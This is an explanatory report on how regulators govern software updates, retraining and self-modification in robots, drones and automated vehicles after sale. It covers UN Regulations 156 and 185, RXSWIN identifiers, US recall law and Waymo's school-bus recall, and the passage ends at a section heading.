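# Governing software updates and self-modification in robots, drones and other embodied AI after sale

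## How robots and drones change after they are sold

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, robot or drone. These machines keep changing after they are sold. Makers send them new software, often wirelessly (an over-the-air update), and some makers collect data from machines in use and retrain the model those machines share. A few machines, so far mostly in laboratories, adjust themselves while they work. A machine's behaviour can also change while its own software stays the same, because a gripper has worn down or because a company has replaced a part of the system that runs on its server.

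Regulators of cars and medical devices have dealt with changes to products after sale for longer than anyone else. Much of that work is deciding which changes need approval, and from whom. The decision depends on what changed inside the machine and how the change came about.

### What there is to change

The control model, which roboticists usually call a policy, is the trained model that turns a machine's sensor readings into decisions or movements. It takes in what the robot senses at a given moment, such as camera images, joint angles and sometimes a spoken or written instruction, and outputs the next command to the motors (Luo, Bai and colleagues, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, 2026). Many recent control models are vision-language-action models, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines as systems that take images and a natural-language instruction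 and directly generate control commands.

A machine may run on more than one model, and its maker may not have built all of them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a contest for simulated household robots. The team built its control model on π0.5, a pretrained model that many groups still adapt to their robots. For 14 tasks, the entry switched to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

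Around the model sit other parts, and each can change separately:

- Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them. Training sets their values, and they determine what the model puts out for a given input.
- Code is the ordinary program text that reads the sensors, runs the model, passes commands to the motors and stops the machine if someone steps in front of it.
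- Settings are values that the code looks up, such as a top speed, a no-fly boundary or the temperature at which an inspection robot raises an alarm. An owner can often change these.
- Stored memory is what the machine keeps from earlier work, for example maps, logs and saved skills.

Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert's corrections could be used to retrain the policy, the model that controls the arm. If the robot mistakes a light touch for a firm hold, engineers could refit its world model, the component that predicts what will happen after an action. The robot could save a recovery that once worked and reuse it next time. Or someone could revise the learning procedure, which governs what attempts the robot collects and how it learns from them. In every case, a person watching would see the arm pick up the object. An inspector who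 compared only the policy's parameters before and after would notice the first repair and could miss the others.

### Five routes of change

The most familiar route is a release, in which the maker sends a new software version to machines already in use. Owners of Spot, the four-legged inspection robot from Boston Dynamics, manage it through a program called Orbit. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that Spot can receive over-the-air updates from Orbit 5.0 onwards. The next version added new workflows and controls for large customers, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*. The maker starts each release and gives it a version number. Every robot that installs it receives the same software, although robots whose owners delay installation keep the old behaviour for longer.

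Makers can also use data from the machines to train the next version. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised handling tasks while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. A training system used the recordings to improve one shared policy and sent it back to the robots. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had contributed no training data. A machine can therefore change because of what happened to other machines. A maker doing this with products already sold would normally send out the retrained model as a release. Robots in the experiment could run different versions of the policy while learning went on, so the machines in a fleet may not always run the same version.

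Online learning can change how a machine behaves while it is in use, without a software release. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) demonstrated this on a four-rotor drone in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*. A small neural network on the drone predicts how motor commands will change its motion, and the controller picks commands whose predicted path stays close to the desired one. They trained the network in simulation, then attached a 350 g load to the real drone. The load made the drone 35% heavier, so the network's predictions were wrong. The onboard computer compared the predicted path with the path flown and corrected the network.

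The correction could reach only a small part of the network. Each layer holds a matrix of weights, W, and the adapted version is

W + U Σ P Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions in the original matrix and stay frozen. Only P, a table of five by five numbers, can change. P starts at zero, so the drone begins with exactly the model its designers trained. Over the whole network this leaves 100 adjustable numbers, about 1% of the weights. The drone reached its intended height of one metre in about seven seconds, while the same drone without adaptation stayed too low. Position error fell by 21% on a figure-of-eight course and by 26% on a circle. A second drone with a different load would presumably settle on different numbers.

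Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, went further and updated the drone's policy itself every five seconds. Within two or three updates, a small drone with extra weight and a fan blowing on it learned to hold its position. The learning ran on a workstation on the ground, though, which sent commands to the drone 50 times a second. It is unclear whether a rule about software "on" an aircraft would cover that arrangement. Both teams also tracked the drone with motion-capture cameras, which a drone working over a farm would not have. The experiments therefore show that the method works under good conditions, but they give little evidence of how common it is in products.

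Self-modification is a change a machine makes to its own model, code, goals or stored skills without a person's approval. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot practises small jobs, such as picking up and placing boxes, then saves the resulting skills and reuses them in longer household tasks. Several robots can practise in parallel and share what they learn. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, read the logs of real robots and rewrote the training software to develop a policy that succeeded 99% of the time on dexterous tasks such as cutting a zip tie. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports 123 rounds of this kind of work on a simulated kitchen robot over several weeks. People could repair the testing software but never a skill.

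Online learning and self-modification overlap, since the drone with the heavy load altered part of its own model. In practice, they differ in how much the designers can foresee. Altawaitan and Atanasov decided in advance which 100 numbers could change, whereas a coding agent can write a program that its designers did not anticipate. Research is still some way from machines that get steadily better at improving themselves. Luo and colleagues found evidence that robots can improve both their behaviour and their learning procedures, but found no study on physical robots that isolated a gain from the improvement process improving itself.

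Finally, behaviour can change without any edit on the machine, for example because hardware ages. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same command produces a different interaction as pads wear, a camera mount shifts or an actuator (the part that moves a joint) heats up. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a similar problem with a joint encoder, the sensor that reports a joint's angle. If wear shifts its zero point, the robot misreads its own posture and moves to the wrong place by the same amount.

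A robot's performance can also change when its surroundings do. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 robot policies on tasks in which something changed partway through, and moving the target object hurt the performance of 11 of them the most. Some policies failed when the camera view changed mid-task even though they could do the same task when it began from the new view.

A machine can also change when someone replaces a remote model it depends on. Spot's images go to a cloud service that reads gauges, counts pallets and looks for spills. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* announced that on 8 April 2026 the service moved every enrolled customer to a version built on Google's Gemini models. The company told customers that accuracy improves "automatically without requiring your team to run manual Orbit software updates". The swap changed how the system interprets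 Spot's images, and the announcement mentions no change to how the robot walks. Boston Dynamics publicised this swap, but its *Tools for Your To-Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* tells customers that model improvements happen "behind the scenes", which suggests that smaller ones may go unannounced. A remote model can also disappear. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported that Moxie, a companion robot, would lose its core functions when its maker shut down and stopped paying for the cloud AI behind its conversations.

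| Route | Who starts the change | Does a release occur? | Do all machines change alike? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by the maker | The maker | Yes | Yes, once owners install it | Spot's 5.1 update |
| Retraining on fleet data | The maker, with data from the machines | Yes | Yes, though versions may differ for a while | Robots learning to package phones |
| Online learning | The machine, within limits its designers set | No | No | Drone adjusting to a heavy load |
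| Self-modification | The machine, or a software agent working on it | No | No, unless machines share the change | Robot saving skills it has practised |
| No edit on the machine | Nobody, or whoever runs a remote model | No | Wear differs by machine; a remote swap reaches every user | Worn joint sensor; new cloud model for Spot |

Real cases will often mix these kinds of change. *Physical AI* points out that a loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new shape of bottle cap may justify more training. If a robot learned to compensate for the loose mount, that would hide the fault from the people who should fix it. *Physical AI* therefore recommends recording the hardware and software configuration alongside what the robot saw, tried and did.

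### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model's parameters stay fixed between releases, while an adaptive model keeps learning in use. The distinction comes up most often in medical regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set it out in a 2019 discussion paper. The agency was concerned that, after distribution, an adaptive algorithm might give a different output from the one originally cleared for the same input. It acknowledged that the traditional way of regulating devices was not designed for such products. At the time, the question mostly concerned future products. In a trade report on the paper, Zagoudis (2019) counted two AI products in clinical use with FDA authorisation, one for diabetic eye disease and one for signs of stroke, and both were locked.

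A robot with a "locked" model can still change after sale, because the word describes only the model's parameters. The robot in *HOST* (2026) picks up a new skill from a single video of a person, stores the video and retrieves it when the task recurs, all with a frozen model. *Teach and Grow* (2026) also keeps its pretrained models fixed while adding to a library of skills and a memory of past diagnoses and repairs. These are not clear cases of self-modification, because a person supplies the demonstration in both. But a maker could truthfully tell a regulator that either model was locked, even though the robot would keep gaining new skills. Hardware wear raises a similar problem, because it changes the readings that a locked model receives.

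### Basic legal terms

Under type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle design meets the rules. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), gives the European Union as its example of this system. The European Commission recently amended the EU's type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

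Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and no authority approves the design first. The United States uses this system for cars. In 1971 its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reminded a builder of tow truck bodies that it does not "approve" vehicles and that certification is the manufacturer's responsibility.

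A recall corrects products already sold that have a safety defect or break a safety standard. In the United States, either the manufacturer or NHTSA can start a vehicle recall, and the manufacturer must then file a public report and offer owners a free remedy.

Premarket authorisation is permission to sell a particular product, which a regulator grants based on evidence the maker submits. The FDA grants it for many medical devices, including ones with AI. However, its authority over software covers only functions that meet the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

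### Why a release makes a convenient trigger

It is natural to write a rule that applies when a maker is about to release new software, because a release has a date and the maker knows about it in advance. Engineers can test the new version against the old one, and a test on one machine gives the regulator some evidence about all the others with the same hardware. Such a rule would also cover retraining on fleet data, provided that the retrained model goes out as a release.

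Assessing updates before release would not work for the drone with the heavy load. Nobody sent it an update, and it finished adapting before an authority could have asked for an assessment. A robot that saves a new skill also produces no release, and its maker may not know that the skill exists. A company that replaces a model on its own server does create a new version, but a rule about software installed on the machine may not cover it. When a sensor wears, the machine changes without any new software.

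How much a rule misses will depend on its wording. An authority could approve a learning process and its limits in advance, which would be fairly easy for a process that adjusts 100 numbers and much harder for an agent that writes its own code. It could also require makers to measure how machines behave in use, whatever causes that behavior to change. A defect can trigger a recall without a new software release, but someone has to notice the defect first.

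## Approving vehicle software updates before release under UN rules

Many governments approve vehicles under rules they write together at the United Nations, in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). One of its working parties, GRVA, drafts the rules for automated and connected vehicles. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and other members apply the regulations under a 1958 treaty and recognise each other's approvals, according to a law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

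UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates, took effect on 22 January 2021 and applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit updates (UN Economic Commission for Europe, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021). Authorities audit the system a maker uses to manage updates rather than inspecting every update. The maker then works out which updates need approval.

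### Auditing the maker's update system

UN Regulation 156 uses the term software update management system, or SUMS, for the processes and procedures a vehicle maker follows to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. A maker needs a certificate for its SUMS before it can apply for type approval under the regulation. To get one, it gives an approval authority documents describing the system, signs a declaration and demonstrates that it has the necessary processes. The authority may leave the checking to a technical service, a testing body that works on its behalf.

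Under UNECE's text, the maker must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system, along with the hardware it runs on, and find out which other systems depend on the one it is updating. Before releasing an update, the maker must identify the vehicles that should receive it and check that it is compatible with their last known configuration. Otherwise, a car that missed the previous update, or that got a different camera during a repair, might install software that nobody had tested on its configuration.

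For wireless updates, the maker must also show how it will check that an update installed while someone is driving does not affect safety. If a wireless update needs a skilled step to complete it, such as recalibrating a sensor, a competent person must be present or in control of the process.

The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the maker still meets the requirements, and can withdraw the certificate if the maker does not. The maker must report changes to its SUMS that affect the certificate. If the certificate expires, existing type approvals stay valid, but the maker needs a current certificate to apply for new ones.

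The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle of the type being approved to verify that the maker has implemented the documented measures. These tests provide evidence about how updates reach the car, but they cannot show whether an update the maker writes two years later will make the car drive worse.

### Deciding whether an update needs approval

For each update, the maker must assess and record whether it:

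- affects a type-approved system, for example by altering a parameter that the authority relied on when it approved the brakes;
- adds, alters or switches on a function that was missing or disabled when the vehicle type received approval, or changes another function or parameter that legislation defines;
- affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation, or gives the vehicle different functions from those it had at registration.

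When an update changes a vehicle's functions, the maker must consider whether the information in the approval file is still correct, whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the type approval.

In a car with steering assistance, an update that redraws the navigation map would normally not affect the approval, and the maker could release it after documenting its assessment. An update that makes the car steer back more forcefully when it drifts out of its lane may change a value in the approval file, and the old steering tests may no longer describe how the car behaves. The maker would then have to go back to the approval authority. Switching on a dormant feature could also require approval, even if the code has been in the car since it left the factory.

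UNECE's text sets out what the maker must write down for every update:

- its purpose
- the systems and functions it may affect, and which of them have type approval
- whether it affects those systems' compliance with other requirements
- whether it changes any parameter on which an approval rests
- whether the maker has sought approval for it
- how, and under what conditions, a vehicle can install it
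- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure
- confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation.

The maker also records the configuration of each relevant approved system before and after the update.

The record must state whether the maker sought approval, so the regulation allows for updates where the maker did not. When a maker does apply, the authority can extend the existing type approval, which means amending it to cover the changed vehicle. A larger change may need a new approval.

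### The maker judges first

Regulation 156 lets the company that wants to release an update judge it first. This is practical because makers issue many small updates, and an authority that examined all of them would spend much of its time on minor changes, such as those to map colours and radio menus. The maker also knows its software better than an outside examiner could.

The weakness is that some mistakes are hard for the authority to detect. If a maker wrongly concludes that an update does not affect the approved functions, it will not apply for an extension, and the authority will have no new file to review. The authority might find the error if it asks for the maker's records. Otherwise, it may learn of the problem only after something has gone wrong on the road. Makers also have a reason to take a narrow view of what an update affects, because getting an extension takes time. But a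 maker that abuses its discretion could lose its SUMS certificate, and with it the ability to get new approvals.

In 2026 governments argued about which authority should supervise makers. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's SUMS and another had granted the type approval. It said the split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that a single authority do both jobs. The UK replied that a management system covers a maker's whole organisation, and that the change would have large consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises UN vehicle documents, lists both papers and a joint proposal on the subject made in May by France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK. In September three industry associations objected that a single-authority rule would lead to double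 or triple approvals of the same system, according to the site's listing for automated driving.

The dispute matters for updates because the SUMS contains the records of why a maker did not apply. An authority that granted the type approval but never audited the SUMS may know little about how the maker decides whether to apply.

### Linking software to approvals with RXSWIN

A modern car needs approvals under many UN regulations, and one update may affect several of them. Regulation 156 uses an identifier called the RXSWIN to track these effects. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. This example comes from a 2026 paper on interpreting the rules, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

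The maker defines each RXSWIN and keeps a register of all the software it covers, before and after every update. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. The maker must change it when a software modification leads to an extension of the existing approval or to a new approval.

If the maker decides that a modification needs neither, the RXSWIN can stay the same, so two cars could show the same RX79SWIN while running different steering software. An inspector can use the identifier to see which approval the software belongs to, but would need the maker's register to find out what had changed since. The 2021 text also lets makers leave RXSWINs off the vehicle if they declare the relevant software versions to the authority and renew the declaration whenever a version changes.

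WP.29 has since revised these provisions through the 01 series of amendments. The proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), dates from August 2025, and the session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that WP.29 recommended it for a vote that November. Under the 2026 interpretation paper's reading of the amended text, a maker that updates registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN for every regulation whose approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for that system. This looks stricter than earlier practice. In 2021, for instance, WP.29 adopted a supplement to the automated lane keeping regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), that permitted a different identification system. The 2026 paper would also drop the duty to declare each new version separately, because the declarations for each regulation would already contain the versions.

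A new interpretation document went to WP.29 in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers how makers can show compliance through documents, presentations and audits, and it refers to ISO 24089, a 2023 international standard. It is meant to make assessments more uniform across countries. The guidance is not mandatory, so makers would still be the first to judge each update.

Updating cars already on the road also creates an administrative problem, because type approval traditionally concerns vehicles that a maker is about to sell. If a company has stopped building a model and wants to release an update that affects an approved function, it needs to extend the approval for a vehicle it no longer produces. A 2026 proposal would amend 13 UN regulations to deal with such cases. It would let makers apply for approvals that distinguish the software in registered vehicles from the software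 in new ones, and clarify that the rules on ending production do not apply when a maker seeks an extension for an update. It would also require makers to tell technical services which hardware and software influence a system's performance. GRVA was considering a formal version, covering all the relevant regulations in its remit, at its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Some regulations already have provisions of this kind. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. In addition to monitoring duties, it has sections on software identification and on modifying and extending an approval. A maker that changes such a system must therefore consult both Regulation 156, which governs how it assesses and delivers the update, and Regulation 171, which sets the requirements that the updated system has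 to meet.

### How UN rules enter EU law

After WP.29 votes for a UN regulation, several steps remain before it becomes part of EU type approval. The European Commission (2025) describes them in a proposal on the EU's position for votes that included one on changes to Regulation 156. The UN first notifies the parties to the 1958 treaty. The text enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months, and each party can then bring it into its own rules. The EU completes that step by publishing the text in the Official Journal. It published Regulation 156 there on 9 March 2021, about seven weeks after the regulation took effect internationally.

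The EU also writes its own type-approval rules. For example, the European Commission (2022) issued rules for fully automated vehicles under an EU regulation on general vehicle safety. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is expected to add the new UN regulation on automated driving to its type-approval framework soon after adoption. Manufacturers would then need approval under the UN regulation to sell cars in the EU that can drive themselves in some conditions without the driver watching the road.

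### Updates to AI functions

Regulation 156 defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions. The weights of a control model are digital data, so a retrained model sent to cars by their maker should count as a software update, just as new code would. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a GRVA document on AI in vehicles, retraining produces a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156.

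WP.29 also adopted guidance specifically about AI in June 2024. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), updates from AI functions "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". The guidance also recommends that makers validate and assess AI systems before deploying them.

The document is firmly worded but is only guidance. GRVA first drafted it as a resolution, then changed the title in January 2024 to reflect how immature the subject was. At WP.29's meeting that March, Canada and the European Commission thought no endorsement was needed yet, because the text would have to change as the technology did. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, wanted WP.29 to endorse it as a first foundation.

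The word "significantly" is hard to apply when a model is retrained. In conventional software, an engineer can often point to the value that changed, such as a maximum steering force, and compare it with the approval file. Retraining can change how the car behaves at a particular kind of junction without changing any declared value. The maker then has to judge whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, which depends on how much the tests covered to begin with. Suppose a retrained model passes all the original approval tests but now brakes later for cyclists in heavy rain, which none of the tests included. A maker that only reran those tests would find no significant change.

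### UN Regulation 185 on automated driving

UN Regulation 185, the new regulation on automated driving, applies to systems that perform the whole driving task within defined conditions, such as motorways in good weather. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

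A safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It supports the argument with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and the approval authority reviews the safety case. Authorities also audit the safety management system, which must cover the vehicle's whole life cycle, according to UN News (2026).

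This approach should suit AI updates better than a fixed list of tests. If a maker retrains the driving model, the claims in the safety case may stay the same while some of the evidence goes out of date, because it came from the earlier version. The maker and the authority can then discuss which evidence to renew. In the cyclist example, an examiner could ask for new results in heavy rain even though no fixed test required them. But this works only if the authority hears about the update, which depends on how large a change must be before the maker has to apply.

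That question appears to be unsettled for automated driving. Inside Global Tech lists software update capabilities among the technical requirements in the May 2026 draft. The drafters had worked on provisions for cyber security and software updates as a separate package. In November 2025 the UK pointed out that the draft still contained a paragraph on validating software updates and that it should have been removed when the group approved an earlier proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs reports that after WP.29 adopted the regulation, the group's list of work for its second phase included "system updates and thresholds" and "software parameter adaptation". This suggests that regulators did not think the regulation had fully dealt with update thresholds.

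In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions with no matching requirement. GRVA has prepared a guidance and interpretation document to help authorities apply the rules consistently. It sent the document to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

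As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, starting a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 treaty object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. A country can accept the regulation but give notice that it will not begin applying it on that date.

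China and the United States take part through a different treaty from 1998. For them, WP.29 adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, a template that each country can choose to turn into national law. China's delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that her country's own regulation builds on the draft of this text and adds more detailed provisions to fit its regulatory system. A maker that sells the same automated car in Germany and China will therefore probably have to meet two sets of requirements and check each update against both.

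### When one model performs every function

The RXSWIN scheme works best when a maker can identify the software responsible for each function, such as steering, braking or lane keeping. Many cars have separate programs for separate functions, but an end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding what the car should do.

The maker of such a car could still assign RXSWINs. Regulation 156 does not require each identifier to refer to different software, so the same model could appear in the registers for steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. But the maker would lose an argument for keeping old test results. If steering and braking are separate programs, it can examine the links between them and may be able to show that a change to the steering does not affect the braking, which gives it good grounds for keeping the old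 braking results. If one model does both jobs, retraining it to handle roundabouts better changes the numbers that also determine when the car brakes. The maker then has to test for an effect on braking because it can no longer use the design to rule one out.

The rules could be applied too strictly or too loosely to retrained models. An authority might decide that each retraining affects every approved function and ask for an extension under each regulation. That would be slow and expensive for a maker that retrains its model every few weeks, and it might delay updates that make the car safer. Alternatively, the maker might rerun its own tests, find that the approved functions still meet their limits, and release the model without applying for an extension. Regulation 156 seems to permit this. The public's protection would then depend on how well the maker's tests represent real driving.

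Under Regulation 185, authorities approve the automated driving system as a whole, which removes part of the problem. A maker could list the entire driving model under a single identifier for that regulation instead of dividing it into functions. But every retraining would then change the approved system, so the maker and the authority would depend heavily on thresholds that the UN group has yet to work out. Driver assistance systems fall outside Regulation 185, and their software must still be divided by function. The 2026 proposal to add software identification to 13 regulations would extend that division, while some makers are moving to models that are not divided this way.

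Japan raised end-to-end systems with the UN group in a paper dated 2 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. According to the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. The paper also describes concerns that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that results can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

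To judge whether an update has changed an approved function, a maker compares the old version with the new one. If results are hard to reproduce because the same version can behave differently in what looks like the same situation, the maker needs many more runs to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Difficulty finding root causes also makes it harder to determine whether the latest update caused a crash.

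Japan proposed that the group identify the issues that end-to-end systems raise, discuss them, including whether such systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. It did not yet propose any rules. Special requirements could be hard to reconcile with the group's terms of reference, which require its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. The group might avoid this conflict by writing requirements about evidence that would apply to any design, such as how a maker shows that a change has not affected other functions. The Netherlands has suggested another approach, an audited AI management system under which model updates would not need re-approval.

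Regulation 156 makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for assessing an update, but when a carmaker buys its driving model from a supplier, the supplier may be the only company that knows how it retrained the model and what data it used. In an October 2026 paper, the UK and its vehicle approval authority examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. They noted that this would allow independent audits and avoid repeated assessments when several vehicle types use the same system. They also warned that it may be hard to divide the requirements between the two companies, that one might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

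The group that will take up these questions was due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

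## Correcting vehicle software after release through US recalls

In the United States, a vehicle maker can send new software to cars already on the road without asking the federal government first. Makers certify their own cars, so there is no government approval that an update could affect. Federal power over updates begins when software turns out to be unsafe, at which point the maker must report the defect and fix it.

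### When an update counts as a recall

The federal motor vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none includes a test of whether an automated car waits for a school bus. But the law requires makers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles meet every standard. Once a maker determines that such a defect exists, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. NHTSA can also investigate, and it can order a recall if the maker refuses to conduct one, though it may have to prove the defect in court.

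A wireless update counts as a recall if its purpose is to correct a safety defect rather than, say, to add a video game. This is true even if every car installed the update before the maker filed any paperwork.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, after a series of crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. In September, Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall notice. On 12 October, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice if its wireless update mitigates a safety defect, and asked why Tesla had not filed one. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It sent the fix wirelessly, and in April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked.

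The company judges its own update first, as it does under UN Regulation 156. It may prefer to call a fix an improvement, because a recall attracts publicity and raises questions about whether the remedy worked. If it does, NHTSA has to learn of the defect some other way.

### What crash reports add

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all of the driving within set conditions, and driver assistance systems such as Autopilot. Under the version in effect since June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

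In January 2026, for example, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

The order can reveal a problem that a maker has not recognised as a defect, but it covers only crashes. A car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody produces no report. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses on 17 October 2025 because of a news story. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought other incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

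### The school bus recall

US states generally require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the bus has finished loading or unloading. In the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation, a driverless Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing near children getting off.

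Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it later filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

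The fault came from the older feature and the new prediction method together. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new method was not meant to change how cars treated school buses. Regulation 156 requires makers to look for such dependencies before release. Waymo's checks before the August release evidently missed this one, and an outside examiner could easily have missed it too.

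Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

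In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. In November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned to file a recall. On 5 December Waymo said that it would file one, but that its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

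Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the fix more than three weeks earlier. The report form dates from a time when recalls were for faulty parts, so Waymo entered the dates of two software releases under "production dates" and "N/A" under part number. It left the fields for violated safety standards blank because the recall was based only on a defect.

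The filing therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and made the software change a formal remedy, whose adequacy NHTSA could later examine.

### Whether the school bus remedy worked

Early evidence suggested that the remedy was not working. The Austin school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Installation of the new software took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved that month may not have had it yet, but the car involved in December should have.

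On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin committed the same violation for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for a school bus coming the other way, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

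The November fix dealt with software that classified the car as blocking the bus. It would not necessarily help when a car sends a question to Waymo's staff and receives a wrong answer. To prevent that, Waymo might have to retrain its staff, change the question or program the car to rely on its own cameras. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's practice of comparing its cars with people.

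On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

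Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The news site Bot Mutiny quoted the reply in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and noted that NHTSA's public document marks the total number of incidents as confidential. A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and it could end with no further action or with NHTSA pressing Waymo for a new or wider recall.

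Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The faulty release reached most of the fleet about nine weeks before the fix was fully installed, and the query came almost a year after that. If the agency counted incidents over that whole year, and the cars met school buses about as often before and after the fix, the weekly rate could have fallen by three-quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix. The agency's statement is therefore good evidence that the violations continued but only weak evidence that the fix did nothing. Waymo's claim about citations has a similar weakness, because violations lead to citations only when police or cameras catch them.

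### Freeway construction zones and smoke

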